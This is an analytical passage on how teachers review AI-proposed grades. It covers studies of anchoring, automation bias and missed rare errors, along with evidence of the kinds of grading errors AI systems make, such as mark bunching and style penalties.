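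The comparison is only suggestive, because the two figures come from different samples and standards. The expert judged 60 essays from across the trial, while the assistants' changes come from the 703 essays they graded with the AI. "Wrong" here means that one expert disagreed. Lu and colleagues found that the assistants' scores varied substantially even after several sessions to align their standards, so some of what the expert called errors may have been judgements that a careful assistant would defend. Such differences in judgement could easily produce a gap of four percentage points on their own.

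Lu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same log, treating the 88.7% of judgements that assistants kept as support for the AI's accuracy. But the assistants could see the AI's answer when they decided on their own. Agreement would have been higher than 88.7% if they had simply deferred to the AI, but even an assistant who thought about each item may have been influenced by the judgement already on the screen, an effect called anchoring.

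Agreement is more informative when people and the AI grade separately. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compares the grades that graduate assistants, undergraduate assistants and a language model gave mathematical proofs. On the quality of the solution, the two groups of assistants agreed 87% of the time, while the graduate assistants and the model agreed 67% of the time. On one later part of a problem, these rates were 93% and 33%. The model often identified real mistakes but graded them more harshly than the assistants did.

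One figure comes from grading proofs and the other from grading economics essays, so subtracting 67% from 88.7% doesn't measure deference to the AI. The subtraction would make sense if both figures came from the same work. Suppose assistants who grade alone agree with the AI on 70% of items, and similar assistants who can see its judgement keep that judgement on 90%. The AI would then have changed their decisions on about a fifth of the items, for better or worse.

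### Why a teacher might leave a proposal alone

The simplest reason for teachers to accept an AI proposal is that it is good. The teaching assistants in the FeedbackWriter trial mostly thought the proposals were good, and by the expert's count they were usually right. Borchers and colleagues warn, however, that teachers may accept a comment without agreeing with it. They may be short of time, have a particular student in mind, or think the change isn't worth the effort.

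In the economics course, the assistants' corrections depended partly on whether they thought a change was worth the effort. During the trial, they changed the AI's judgements thousands of times but corrected its highlighting of relevant sentences only 11 times. Accuracy alone doesn't explain a roughly 200-fold difference. In interviews, the assistants said they used the highlights only to find the right passage and saw no point in correcting them afterwards, whereas the judgements fed into students' scores. Teachers may likewise notice that a comment is clumsy but leave it because it is harmless.

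Time pressure is also hard to detect from how often teachers change proposals. A teacher who stops checking late at night will leave a long run of proposals unchanged, but so will a teacher who receives a run of good ones. Timing data can help to tell the two apart. The FeedbackWriter assistants took about as long with the AI as without it, so they are unlikely to have approved its judgements wholesale without reading the essays. This is arguably better evidence of a real review than the 88.7%. However, the assistants also sent many more comments with the AI, about 15 per first draft on the second assignment compared with 7.5 without it, and may have spent some of their time choosing and editing those comments instead of checking judgements.

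The assistants' own accounts are only partly reassuring. According to Lu and colleagues, all those interviewed said they formed their own judgement before checking the AI's. But one also preferred the AI to be too strict, because if it wrongly passed an item, "I might skip over something." Someone who always judged the item first would have less reason to worry about that.

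## How a proposed grade pulls the teacher's own judgement

A teacher can read every word of an essay and still be influenced by the AI's proposed grade. This effect is called anchoring, and it draws the number a person gives towards one they have already seen. Unlike a teacher who rubber-stamps the proposed grade, an anchored teacher does judge the work, but starts from that grade and may not move far enough away from it.

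A simple formula expresses the strength of the pull as a weight:

weight = (final grade − own grade) / (proposed grade − own grade)

The teacher's "own grade" is the one they would have given without seeing the proposal. The weight is how far the teacher moved from that grade, as a fraction of the distance to the proposal. Suppose a teacher would have given an essay 8, the AI proposes 5, and the teacher settles on 7. The weight is (7 − 8) / (5 − 8), or one third. A weight of 0 means the teacher ignored the proposal, and a weight of 1 means they copied it. If the teacher reacted against the 5 and gave a 9, the weight would be negative. If the teacher's own grade and the proposal are the same, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

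A high weight on the proposal improves the grade when the teacher has misread the essay and the AI has not. When the proposal is wrong and the teacher would have been right, the weight is the share of the error that remains after review. If an essay in the invented class deserves a 5 and the AI proposes a 7, a teacher who would have given the 5 but gives the proposal a weight of 0.5 settles on 6. By the standard set for that class, the teacher has caught the error, because 6 is within a point of the fair grade, but half of the error remains. If the AI had proposed a 9, the same weight would have left the student with a 7, which is two points too high.

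Teachers who have seen a proposed grade cannot reliably say what they would have given without it. To estimate that grade, researchers can ask teachers to record one before the proposal appears, or show the same essay without a proposal to a similar group of teachers and use that group's average.

An average weight of 0.5 across a hundred teachers can mean that all of them moved halfway to the proposed grade, or that fifty copied it and fifty ignored it. In the second case, if the copied grades were wrong, fifty students are left with the whole error.

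### Examiners who could see the first mark

Exam boards sometimes have a second examiner re-mark a script, so they encountered anchoring decades before language models existed. For *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them* (Murphy, 1979), two senior examiners re-marked photocopies of 200 scripts from a British school exam. Half still carried the original examiner's marks and comments, and half were clean. According to *Exploring second phase samples* (Billington, 2009), the gap between the old and new marks was about twice as large on the clean scripts as on the marked ones.

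Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, made the same comparison with 200 GCSE scripts in Classical Greek and 200 in English. The senior examiners' results were:

| | Classical Greek (out of 60) | English (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Same mark as the original, marks removed | 17% | 3% |
| Same mark as the original, marks visible | 50% | 36% |
| Average gap from the original, marks removed | 1.97 | 5.64 |
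| Average gap from the original, marks visible | 0.67 | 1.84 |

In both subjects, the average gap between the examiners' marks and the original marks was about a third as large when the examiners could see the original marks. If all the examiners moved toward the original mark by the same proportion, they closed about two-thirds of the gap, which means they gave that mark a weight of roughly 0.67.

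Without a fair grade for each script, we can't tell whether this made the marks worse. Vidal Rodeiro suggests that examiners may be unable to ignore an earlier mark however hard they try, or that the comments may persuade them to agree with it for a reason they would have missed on their own. In English, senior examiners who marked clean scripts gave about three marks more on average than the original examiners had, but the difference fell to about half a mark when they could see the original marks. The original marks may have been too strict, and seeing them may have stopped the senior examiners from correcting them. Or the senior examiners may have been too generous when they couldn't see the original marks, especially as the study skipped the full meeting at which examiners normally agree on a standard.

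The examiners spent as long on the marked scripts as on the clean ones, getting through five or six an hour, though some had expected the marked ones to go faster. This makes the grading times in the FeedbackWriter trial less reassuring, because a reviewer can take the full time and still shift their own grade towards the number on the page.

Universities try to stop one human marker's grade from influencing another's. LSE's *Marking and moderation* makes double-blind marking the default for work that counts towards a result, and lists "sighted" double marking, in which the second marker can see the first marker's grade, as a separate procedure. A teacher who reads an essay with the AI's grade beside it is in the position of a sighted second marker.

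### A wrong 5 out of 10

The examiners in these older studies saw real marks, most of which were presumably reasonable. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers a deliberately wrong grade. They recruited 1,339 working teachers across Greece for an online survey that took a median of seven minutes. The teachers were about 50 years old on average, with about 20 years of experience. The reward was a 50-cent donation to charity.

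Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject. The answer had five elements, each listed as correct or incorrect. The exercise came with a grade of 5 out of 10, which the survey attributed at random to a colleague or an AI grading system. No AI had produced the grade. The team designed the exercises with a focus group that included three educators, then used ChatGPT to check that AI graders make similar mistakes.

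In the harsh version, four of the five elements were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed 5 was three points too low. In the lenient version, only one element was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was three points too high. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the exercise deserved. Goulas and colleagues measured how far each grade was from the fair grade, in either direction. A teacher who kept the 5 would be off by 3, and one who fully corrected it would be off by 0.

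| Fair grade | Who the 5 supposedly came from | Mean gap from the fair grade | Rough weight (gap / 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Colleague | 1.384 | 0.46 |
| 8 | AI | 1.584 | 0.53 |
| 2 | Colleague | 1.930 | 0.64 |
| 2 | AI | 1.813 | 0.60 |

When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair grade if they believed it came from an AI than if they believed it came from a colleague. The raw difference is 0.2 points, or about 14% of the gap between the teachers' grade and the fair grade in the colleague group. The published figure is 22% (0.300 / 1.384), based on a regression that adjusts for differences between the groups, such as subject, county, age and how leniently the teacher had graded an earlier exercise. Such adjustment is normal and can make an estimate more precise, but the 95% confidence interval still runs from 0.10 to 0.50 points, or roughly 8% to 36%.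 The raw figure is well inside that range, so the difference between 14% and 22% is not very important.

When the grade was too lenient, the AI label made no statistically significant difference. This result alone is weak evidence that the label doesn't matter for lenient grades, because the interval is wide (−0.63 to 0.41) and includes the effect found in the harsh case. The stronger evidence comes from Goulas and colleagues' analysis of both cases together, which found that the label's effect differed significantly between them.

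### How much of the pull came from the label

Every teacher in the experiment saw a proposed grade, so comparing the AI and colleague groups measures only the effect of the label, not the full effect of seeing a proposed grade. Most of the gap had nothing to do with AI. In the harsh case, teachers who thought they were checking a colleague's grade were off by 1.384 points, 87% of the gap in the AI group.

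The weights in the table estimate the whole pull, but only roughly, because they depend on a guess about what grades the teachers would have given on their own. Dividing the gap by 3 assumes that every teacher would have given the fair grade. The weights would be lower if the teachers would have given the harsh exercise an average of 7 instead, perhaps because they thought the missing element was worth more than two points. If nobody went above 8, the final grades averaged about 6.6 with the colleague's label and 6.4 with the AI's. The weights would then be 0.19 and 0.29, which is less than half the table's figure for the colleague and a little over half for the AI.

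The gap also doesn't show whether a grade erred toward the proposed one or away from it. A teacher who gave the harsh exercise a 10 was two points from the fair grade, but in the opposite direction from the proposed 5. Goulas and colleagues repeated the analysis without grades that went past the fair one and still found the effect of the label. The averages in the table include those grades.

The larger weights in the lenient case should be read with the same caution. They might mean that a proposed grade pulls harder when it is too generous. But many teachers may be reluctant to give anyone a 2 out of 10, in which case they would have given a grade well above the fair one even without a proposal.

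It is also unclear how many teachers corrected the grade. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a statement from the university of one of the researchers, describes the AI label as reducing "the likelihood of correction", but the main outcome is an average distance, which different grading patterns could produce. If each teacher either kept the 5 or changed it to an 8, then 46% kept a colleague's harsh grade and 53% kept the AI's. If every teacher instead chose a grade in between, nobody kept the 5. Goulas and colleagues mention dense clusters of grades "at the benchmark grade" as a sign of anchoring, but elsewhere in the article the benchmark is the fair grade. A cluster there would mean that many teachers had corrected the error completely and, given the average, that others had stayed close to the 5.

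The teachers' task was easy. They only had to count the correct elements on a list, and they could take as long as they liked, so an average error of about 1.5 points is rather striking. The effect on grading a real essay is less clear. Goulas and colleagues say that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make teachers rely more on the AI or could prompt more independent judgement. The survey's low stakes may also have made teachers less careful than they would be in real grading, since no student would suffer from a careless answer. Carelessness could have widened the gap under both labels, but it would not explain the difference between them.

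The experiment's registration raises another doubt. Researchers register a plan in advance so that they cannot choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. In the public version of this plan, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (2024), Goulas and Megalokonomou proposed to recruit 600 teachers, compare an AI label with a human one, and measure how close teachers' grades came to the first grader's. The public plan mentions different scenarios but does not separate harsh from lenient grades. Part of the entry is not public, so they may well have planned the split. The main finding depends on it. When the two cases are pooled, the raw effects nearly cancel out, and the AI label leaves teachers only about 0.04 points further from the fair grade.

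### Which teachers the label affected most

In the harsh case, the AI label had a larger effect on some groups of teachers. The effect was 0.46 points for those under 51, 0.44 for those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.53 for humanities teachers and 0.49 for those who rated themselves as highly competent with technology. It was close to zero for older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and maths teachers, and those who rated themselves as less competent with technology. Men and women did not differ significantly, and no group showed a significant effect in the lenient case.

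These results attracted attention because they suggest that a school's keenest users of AI might be its worst reviewers. Goulas and colleagues urge caution about the differences because some of the confidence intervals overlap, for example those for younger and older teachers. The groups probably overlap as well, since younger teachers may also be the ones who feel confident with technology, and two of the findings would then reflect the same effect. The measure of confidence with technology is also crude. Teachers rated themselves from −5 to 5 and the median was 4, so teachers in the "low" group may still have felt fairly competent.

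Monash Business School also describes these teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade, which the estimates do not establish. The estimates are differences between the AI label and the colleague label within each group. Suppose younger teachers miss the fair grade by 1.1 points when the proposed grade is labelled as a colleague's and by 1.6 when it is labelled as an AI's, while older teachers miss it by 1.6 under both labels. The label would affect only the younger teachers, yet they would correct the AI as well as the older teachers do and correct a colleague better. A school that took AI reviews away from its younger staff because of this experiment could gain nothing.

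### Why teachers let a harsh AI grade stand

After entering their grade, the teachers rated the original grader on five qualities: ability, good intent, responsibility, fairness, and whether they understood the reasons for the grade. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of the label into a part that runs through an opinion about the grader and a part that doesn't. For perceived ability, the part that runs through the opinion is a product:

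indirect effect = (effect of the AI label on perceived ability) × (effect of perceived ability on the gap)

In the harsh case this product is 0.218 points. Goulas and colleagues divide it by the total of 0.300 and conclude that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect. Perceived responsibility accounts for 0.143 points, or nearly half. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap. Goulas and colleagues explain the result by saying that teachers take strictness as a sign of ability and so leave a harsh AI's grade alone.

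This explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the colleague as more able than the AI in both cases, though by a smaller margin in the harsh one. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, the first number in the product is negative, and the product can be positive only if the second number is negative too. Teachers who thought more highly of the grader would then have ended up closer to the fair grade, which is the opposite of deferring to a grader because it seems competent. Adjusting for teachers' characteristics might change the sign of a small difference in ratings, but an explanation that depends on this would be fragile. In the lenient case the signs fit the explanation, because teachers thought less of the AI and a lower opinion of the grader went with a fairer grade.

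The order of the questions adds to the uncertainty. Teachers rated the grader after grading, so a teacher who had left the 5 unchanged may have rated the grader as able in order to be consistent. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive and do not treat it as proof of causation.

Their data also fit a different explanation, in which the colleague matters more than the AI. Teachers' opinion of a colleague depended on whether the mistake was harsh or lenient, whereas their opinion of the algorithm hardly changed. Perhaps teachers think a colleague who gives a good answer 5 out of 10 is being unreasonable and make a point of correcting the grade, but don't react that way to an algorithm. They would then correct the AI's grade less even if they trusted the AI no more than the colleague. To find out which explanation is right, an experiment would need a group that saw no proposed grade,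 or one that saw a 5 with no source.

The teachers expressed little trust in AI grading. On a scale from −5 to 5, their average belief that AI can grade fairly was 0.03, and their average willingness to let it grade was −1.03, even though nearly half used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons. In an interview for Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou called the gap between what the teachers said and what they did the most surprising result. The experiment gives a head teacher no evidence that staff who make sceptical remarks about AI will check its grades carefully.

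Some teachers explained their reservations in a comment box. One asked whether an AI could take account of a student's illness, or of lessons missed because the teacher was away. Another mentioned learning difficulties. A third asked how to grade a girl from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. About three-quarters of the comments that raised objections were moral ones like these, and the rest concerned technical limits, such as whether AI can grade humanities subjects.

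The objections do not explain why teachers left harsh AI grades alone, since almost all of these circumstances are reasons to give a student more credit. They may help explain the large gaps in the lenient case, because teachers used to making allowances might give a weak answer a 4 without being anchored at all. They also show a limit of the fair grade as a benchmark, since some of these teachers evidently think a grade should reflect more than the work. An institution that wants teachers to adjust AI grades for illness or hardship should say so, because otherwise adjustments made out of compassion will look like grading errors.

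### Experiments with a group that saw no AI

An experiment can measure the full effect of a proposed grade only if some teachers grade the same work without one. No published experiment appears to have done this with deliberately wrong AI grades, but two have done something similar with other kinds of judgement.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025; not the CoGrader team) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online recruitment site to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. To count as effective, praise had to be specific and credit effort, so "good job" would not pass. Participants judged 20 examples without AI, and further sets of 20 in which an AI labelled each example "correct" or "incorrect". The AI was wrong on four examples in each of these sets.

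On examples where the AI was wrong, tutors made the wrong judgement 66% of the time when they saw its verdict and 52% of the time without AI. For people who were not tutors, the error rate rose from 54% to 76%. Of every 100 such judgements, tutors got 48 right without AI and 14 fewer with it, while the others got 46 right without AI and 22 fewer with it. As fractions of the judgements each group got right without AI, these drops are about 0.3 and 0.5, which are the closest equivalents to a weight when the answer is only yes or no.

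Without a no-AI group for comparison, all of the 66% would have looked like the AI's effect. The experiment in Greece may overstate the AI's effect in the same way, because nobody knows how far from the fair grade the teachers would have been on their own. Tutors' overall accuracy was about 70% with or without the AI's verdict, because they lost roughly as much on the wrong verdicts as they gained on the right ones. Experience seems to have protected tutors somewhat from wrong verdicts, but they averaged only 22 years old, so this may not apply to teachers with 20 years in the classroom.

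*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports the other experiment, in which 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university read short classroom scenarios, each with four possible teaching plans and four possible reasons. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was that the student was not engaged and that the teacher should call on students at random. A panel of experts had decided that silence alone was not good evidence of disengagement.

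Trainees who saw misleading advice before answering chose both the right plan and the right reason 37% of the time. In 47% of cases, they reproduced both the plan and the reason given in the bad advice. Their odds of a right answer were about 42% lower than those of trainees who had no AI. When the advice was good, they did better than the group without AI. Yan mainly wanted to know whether answering first would protect trainees from misleading advice, and found that it did to a considerable extent.

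These results are good evidence that a wrong suggestion can pull people who work in education away from answers they would have got right. They don't measure how large this effect would be on grades, because the participants chose among fixed options and couldn't compromise, whereas a teacher torn between an 8 and a proposed 5 can give a 7.

Of the grading studies, *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) comes closest to measuring how much weight teachers give a proposed grade. Ten student teachers and five experienced English teachers scored 50 essays by Chinese high-school students. They then saw an AI's scores, explanations and confidence figures, and could revise their own scores. Agreement with the reference scores, measured by a weighted kappa, rose from 0.53 to 0.66 for the student teachers and from 0.71 to 0.77 for the experienced teachers, though the second increase was not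 statistically significant with only five teachers. The AI alone reached 0.73.

The pull probably helped here, as it should when an inexperienced grader moves towards a better one. The experiment recorded each grader's own score, so a researcher with the data could calculate a weight for every essay, but the published results measure agreement rather than how far each score moved. The study also did not include any deliberately wrong scores. Its limitations section lists whether unreliable AI feedback could mislead graders as a question for later work.

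Two larger trials could supply the missing comparison. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) is a registered trial in which 1,500 teachers were to grade short pieces of student work with no AI, with a suggested grade, or with a suggested grade and a brief explanation. Some of the suggestions would be wrong. The average grade from the group without AI would serve as the teacher's own grade in the formula. If that group gave an answer 7.6 on average, and teachers who saw a proposed 5 gave it 6.3, the weight on the proposed grade would be (6.3 − 7.6) / (5 − 7.6), or 0.5. The trial was due to end in January 2026, but its registry entry lists no results and none appear to have been published.

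The other trial has a more realistic task. In *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali planned to give 3,000 teachers a real handwritten script to mark. A third would work without AI, a third would have an ordinary chatbot, and a third would have an assistant set up to be either fair or systematically harsh. Comparing the harsh assistant with no AI would show how much a biased assistant shifts teachers' marks. However, teachers may not ask the assistant for a grade, so the effect could be weaker than that of a grade already on the screen. The researchers also planned to vary the student's name to test whether AI help reduces or worsens any bias the name triggers. This trial was due to end in July 2026 and has no published results either. In August, Monash Business School still described AI and teachers' grading biases as a topic for future projects.

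## Which grading errors a reviewer is likely to miss

A teacher anchored by the AI's proposed grade has at least formed an opinion of the essay. Teachers miss other wrong grades because they never look for a problem, or look and see nothing wrong.

### Automation bias

Psychologists call this failure automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Studies in aviation and monitoring found that people overlook problems an automated system fails to flag and act on wrong advice it gives. A teacher might not check an essay's sources because the AI raised no concern about them, or might accept a deduction for omitting a counter-argument that appears on the third page.

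*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a definition in which an automated cue serves as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In grading, this would mean that a teacher relies on the AI's proposed 7 instead of reading the essay and deciding on a grade.

### Why people miss rare errors

A teacher can catch more of the grading errors just by becoming more suspicious, but will then also raise more false alarms by objecting to acceptable grades.

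Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse tasks like spotting wrong grades, separates sensitivity from criterion. Sensitivity is how well a teacher can tell a wrong grade from a right one, and the criterion is how much evidence the teacher wants before calling a grade wrong. Two teachers with equal sensitivity can catch very different shares of the wrong grades if one is more reluctant to object.

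People become more reluctant to report errors when errors are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for a target, such as a letter among other letters or a weapon in a suitcase. In such experiments, making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30–40%. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one (the pooled criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to recognise targets (sensitivity) did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported the most extreme results.

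Attention also matters. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

These findings may not carry over to grading. Older vigilance research used signals that vanished after a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical scan stays in view until the radiologist moves on, and the same is true of an essay. Caruso and colleagues did include searches where the material stayed in view, and they found no sign that professional experience protected people.

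Teachers' lack of feedback is a better reason to doubt that the effect applies to them. The effect was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and teachers almost never learn that they approved a wrong grade. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, and people start to include doubtful examples as clear ones become scarce. A teacher who rarely sees a bad grade might similarly start to question grades that are only debatable.

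Labelling images one at a time is closer to grade review than searching a suitcase is, and it showed the usual pattern. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. When 10% of the images were targets, the same share as the wrong grades in the invented class, individuals in one of the studies missed more than half of them. Pooling several people's judgements led to even more misses, because the majority was usually wrong about the targets. A second reviewer would still help if either reviewer could stop a grade alone.

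### The closest test in education

No published experiment appears to have varied how often an AI's grades are wrong and counted how many of the wrong grades teachers catch. In the experiment with Greek teachers, each teacher saw a single exercise with a wrong grade, so it cannot show how the error rate affects what teachers catch. Results from the registered trial by Goulas and colleagues are not yet available.

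The closest evidence comes from *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a study of 12 raters with teaching experience, recruited from Taiwanese universities. The raters first scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, without help. They then saw an AI's score and reasons for each criterion, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. Dong and colleagues had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to analyse. The raters knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores.

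Raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. At those rates, a teacher reviewing the invented class would question about 5 of the 12 wrong grades and 11 of the 108 acceptable ones. Raters caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Even the smallest planted errors, at two points, were half the distance from 1 to 5, comparable to giving a 3 out of 10 to an essay that deserves an 8.

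It probably helped the raters that they had already scored every video themselves, that they were warned to verify rather than copy, and that errors were common, since Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the 120 scores. In the standard signal detection model, a 44% detection rate with 10% false alarms corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1.1. If rarer errors made the same raters more cautious, so that their false alarm rate fell to 3%, their detection rate would fall to about 23% at the same sensitivity.

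On the other hand, judging a video is probably harder than judging an essay against a good rubric. The raters agreed only moderately with one another on scores. All 12 accepted a biology video that placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, a mistake the AI caught. One rater admitted to not knowing enough to judge it.

Dong and colleagues also report that raters revised their scores only 21% of the time after seeing a planted error, and conclude that people often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating. This is less worrying than it sounds, because a rater who had already given a fair score had no reason to change it after seeing a wrong one. In grade review, by contrast, a teacher who does nothing leaves the AI's grade in place.

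### Gross errors

Current systems make gross errors, meaning errors that a competent person would notice on reading the work. Times Higher Education describes a study in which two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays. In one case, the AI's mark and the human's differed by 40 out of 100. A teacher has a good chance of noticing such an error by reading the essay, but almost no chance otherwise unless the grade itself looks odd.

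Massachusetts uses AI to score the essays in its MCAS school tests. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that in mid-July 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some preliminary scores didn't fit her students' essays. The district's assistant superintendent re-rated three of them. Two seemed to be off by one and two points, which might be ordinary disagreement, but the third had a 0 out of 7 and she gave it a 6. Essay scores cover both the development of ideas and standard English, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, so the zero meant no credit for either.

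The school reported the problem, and the testing contractor traced it to a temporary technical fault and had the affected essays rescored. The fault had hit about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or fewer than one in 500. (The education department described this as one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 divided by 145 is nearly ten.)

The state already had people score 10% of the essays to check for discrepancies. If that sample was random and covered the period of the fault, it should have contained about 140 of the faulty scores, yet the department says it learned of the problem when districts reviewed their results. The teacher was better placed than a scorer working through a sample because she knew what these students could do and wasn't trying to clear a queue of approvals. This is encouraging evidence that teachers can catch gross errors, but it doesn't show how many they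 catch, because nobody knows how many other teachers saw a wrong score and didn't question it.

In Texas, schools have to ask for a second look. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Texas Tribune, gives a figure of 64,489 requests to rescore written answers in the state's reading tests this spring. Human scorers raised more than 13,300 of the scores, about one for every five requests. A computer had given 58% of those scores and people had given the other 42%, so the challenges exposed plenty of human errors too. (The Texas engine is not generative AI.)

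### Plausible errors near a grade boundary

A plausible error is harder to catch because a reasonable teacher might have given the same grade. The best current evidence on such errors in long essays is OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a May 2026 report on 761 psychology essays from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mark each essay out of 100, combined the three marks, and compared the result with the official mark.

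| | Same degree band as the official mark | Average gap in marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 |

Most British degree bands are ten marks wide on a 100-mark scale. If essays were spread evenly within those bands, a five-mark error would put about half of them in the wrong one. For example, an essay that deserves 62, an upper second, becomes a lower second at 57. By the two-point standard of the invented class, this wouldn't count as an error. A teacher who reads the essay with a proposed 57 on the screen will probably find enough weaknesses to justify it.

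Having the AI grade the same work again would not expose many of these errors. When OpRaise had the models re-mark 100 essays over five days, Gemini and Claude repeated their marks at least 98% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 84% of the time. The models also agreed with one another more than with the human markers, so a second model that gives the same mark as the first may be making the same mistake.

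A wrong grade is especially convincing when the reason for it is partly true. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses*, the model marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. It also sometimes penalised a proof for using a different approach from the instructor's solution. In both cases the AI describes the proof accurately, so a reviewer who checks its reason against the proof will find no mistake. To catch the error, the reviewer has to ask whether the reason justifies a deduction.

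*Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (2026) found that 49.1% of the disagreements between AI and human graders in an engineering course were about interpretation, such as whether an answer had implicitly addressed the question. Only 7.5% arose because the AI rejected an answer mathematically equivalent to the correct one, sometimes after recognising the equivalence. A teacher can check equivalence with a little algebra, but may accept the AI's interpretation of an answer simply because it came first.

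A reviewer may also miss what the AI leaves out. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) found that AI models grading work in a software engineering course detected students' misconceptions at a rate of only 5–7%, well below the instructors' rate. Their feedback could be accurate about what an answer omitted without identifying what the student had misunderstood. A teacher who checks each sentence of such a comment will find nothing to correct, and will have to notice the misconception in the student's answer without a prompt.

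An AI's grading errors may also fall on work that is hard for people to judge. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions, none of them about grading, on which an AI had low confidence. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, and people who saw its suggestions adopted the wrong answers more often than not. If grading works the same way, the share of errors a teacher catches on easy scripts will overstate the share they catch on difficult ones.

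### Patterns across a class

Some errors show up only when a reviewer compares marks across many scripts. The OpRaise models, for example, bunched their marks towards the middle. On average, they gave several marks too few to essays that humans had marked at 75 and several too many to essays that humans had marked at 50. The bioscience study found the same tendency. Deborah Talmi, who leads the OpRaise project, told the University of Cambridge (2026) that grading that relies heavily on such models "underestimates brilliance".

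Any imperfect marker would produce part of this effect, because the essays that a human marked at 75 include some that the human overrated, and a second opinion will tend to be lower. The spread of the marks is stronger evidence of bunching. A second human would normally spread the marks about as widely as the first, but the AI marks had 47% to 82% of the human spread, depending on the model and the university. OpRaise tried telling the models what distribution to expect and instructing them to correct for the bias, but the bunching remained even with the best prompts.

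A teacher may well accept a proposed 70 for an essay that deserves 75, or a proposed 54 for one that deserves 50, and each decision is defensible on its own. To see that the best students are losing marks and the weakest are gaining them, the teacher would have to compare the whole class's marks with those from earlier years or with a set the teacher has graded alone.

Writing style can produce a similar pattern. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions and then rewrote each with grammar errors, in informal language, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They told two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, to grade the content and ignore the style. For essays, the average penalties out of 10 were:

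| | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In maths and programming the penalties were mostly close to zero. The study is small, with 20 essay questions and two old models, and rewriting an argument in slang may make it less precise as well as less formal. But OpRaise found a related bias in newer models and real essays. The AI tended to give higher marks to essays that were longer or had more complex sentences or a wider vocabulary, while human marks were almost unrelated to these features. The effects were small to medium.

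A careful reviewer would nearly always miss a style penalty of about one point. Suppose 30 of the 120 students in the invented class write in a non-native style and each loses a point. Each grade is within a point of the fair one, so a teacher could read all 30 essays, reasonably approve every grade, and leave the group's average a point too low. The teacher may also share the bias, and then the lower grades will look right.

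Other class-wide errors are unrelated to the students' writing. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model Grok grade 50 graduate reports separately, then again in one long conversation that included all the earlier reports. The grades shifted significantly, and so did the students' ranking. Agreement between the two methods was 0.37, where 1 is perfect consistency, compared with at least 0.67 when Grok repeated the separate grading. A student's grade therefore depended partly on whether other students' reports were in the conversation. A teacher who sees only one grade for each report can't tell what grade the other method would have given.

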